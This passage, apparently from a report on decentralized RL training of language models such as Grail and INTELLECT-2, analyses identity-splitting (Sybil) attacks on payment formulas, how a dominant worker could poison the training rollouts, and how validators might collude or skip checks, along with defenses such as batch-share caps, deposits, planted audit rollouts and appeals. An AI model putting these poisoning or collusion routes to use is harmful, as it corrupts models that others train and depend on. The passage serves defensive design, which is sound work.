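Many limits apply to each worker separately, so an operator can get around them by registering as several workers. This *identity splitting*, also known as a Sybil attack, lets the operator spread a penalty's effect across them, collect several trial periods or exceed a limit on how much one worker can supply.

Grail discouraged it through its payment formula. Each worker's score was its share of the valid rollouts, raised to the fourth power. An operator with share x that splits its work between two identities gets

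2 × (x/2)⁴ = x⁴/8

so it keeps one eighth of its original score. With ten equal identities, it keeps a thousandth. If pay is proportional to score, an operator that had been level with a single rival would see its share of the pay fall from 50% to 11% after splitting in two.

Any power above 1 makes splitting lower the score, but higher powers also concentrate the pay:

| Power | Score left after splitting in two | Pay for workers that supply 50%, 30% and 20% of rollouts |
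|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50%, 30%, 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 65.8%, 23.7%, 10.5% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 86.6%, 11.2%, 2.2% |

Templar Research chose the fourth power partly to push workers to produce more, and it seems to have worked. The top worker produced 7,000 rollouts per window, about 55 times the 128 from a single A100 running the standard software. Its score was (7,000/128)⁴, or about nine million, times as high, so the smaller worker would have earned essentially nothing.

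Later versions of the software still put small operators at a disadvantage. According to Grail's miner guide, a basic setup needs two GPUs with at least 40 GB of memory each and produces about 600 rollouts per window, while the eight-GPU setup produces 4,477. Under a fourth-power formula, the eight-GPU setup would score about 3,100 times as high as the basic one.

This concentration makes poisoning easier for whoever controls the largest worker. Templar Research calculated their training curves from about 440 prompts per window with 16 answers each, or 7,040 rollouts. If the trainer learned from those rollouts, the workers supplied between 21,000 and 28,000 in total, and the top worker provided a quarter to a third of them. Blagoev and colleagues gave their attacker a quarter of the rollouts. By this estimate, the top worker could have supplied almost all the rollouts the trainer used in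 a window if its groups ranked highest.

The formula is also weakest against a dominant operator. If one operator produces 7,000 rollouts and ten rivals produce 128 each, the operator can split into ten identities and still collect 99.9% of the pay, because its rivals' scores are so small. A saboteur who doesn't care about pay has even less reason to avoid splitting.

A limit on paid rollouts can bring back the incentive for an operator to split its work across several identities. In April 2026, Grail raised its limit on unique rollouts from 1,500 to 5,000 per window. An operator that can produce 10,000 can be paid for all of them only by using a second identity.

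Separating payment from influence on the model would be safer. A trainer can pay a large worker for everything it produces but let no worker supply more than, say, 5% of a training batch. An attacker would then need five identities to reach the 25% share in Blagoev and colleagues' experiments. The limit is useful only if each new identity costs something, so a deposit does help against saboteurs in this case. A trainer can also give up permissionless entry and accept only operators whose identity it has confirmed.

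### Who checks the validators

A dishonest validator can approve a partner's bad rollouts or reject a competitor's good ones. A lazy validator can approve everything without checking, and it will still be right 99% of the time if 99% of rollouts are honest. INTELLECT-2 avoided both problems because Prime Intellect ran validators it trusted. This is the simplest solution for any project with a central trainer, since the participants already depend on the trainer to update the model properly.

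Projects that let outsiders validate need other safeguards. ORO Agents' *how we stop miners from abusing our incentive mechanism* describes an open network in which validators can collude with workers and anything used in an evaluation soon becomes public. It concludes that every defense has to work even if the attacker knows its design. For rollouts, this means the rules for choosing samples can be public, but the random choice must be made after workers submit their rollouts.

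A trainer can audit validators in much the same way as workers, by mixing in rollouts whose correct verdict it already knows. To make a bad one, it can generate text with a compressed model. A validator that approves everything will miss it, so laziness loses money when

share of planted rollouts × (validator's pay + deposit) > cost of a check

If a validator earns 1 per check and spends 0.8 on it (again, invented numbers), the deposit must exceed 39 when 2% of the rollouts are planted, and 7 when 10% are. Honest rollouts from the trainer's own machines can also serve as tests, because a validator that rejects them is either faulty or dishonest. However, planted rollouts must look ordinary, and a validator that colludes with one worker could judge them all correctly and still approve its partner's work.

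VeriLLM, which assumes that most validators are honest, relies partly on appeals to a larger group of them. In the example payments from Wang and colleagues, a worker earns 6 if the validators accept its result and loses 2 if they reject it. If it wins an appeal, it earns the full 6, and if it loses, its total loss is 10. An appeal is therefore worthwhile when

6p − 10(1 − p) > −2

where p is the chance of winning. This simplifies to p > 0.5. An honest worker should have a better than even chance in front of a mostly honest group, and a cheat should have a worse one, so only the honest worker has a reason to appeal. Validators who disagree with the majority lose 2, which encourages honesty only as long as the majority is honest.

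Grail's code and training records were public, so a worker could in principle repeat a failed check and show that the validator was wrong. This helps only if someone has the authority to correct the result. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that after grail's developer left Bittensor, community members restarted its network from the public code without a central operator. It is unclear who, if anyone, now trains a model there or settles disputes between workers and validators.

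After the departure, Bittensor's co-founder proposed making owners of such networks lock up some of their own tokens. The lock-up resembles a worker's deposit, but its main purpose is to discourage owners from leaving suddenly. An owner could keep its tokens locked and still run dishonest validators.
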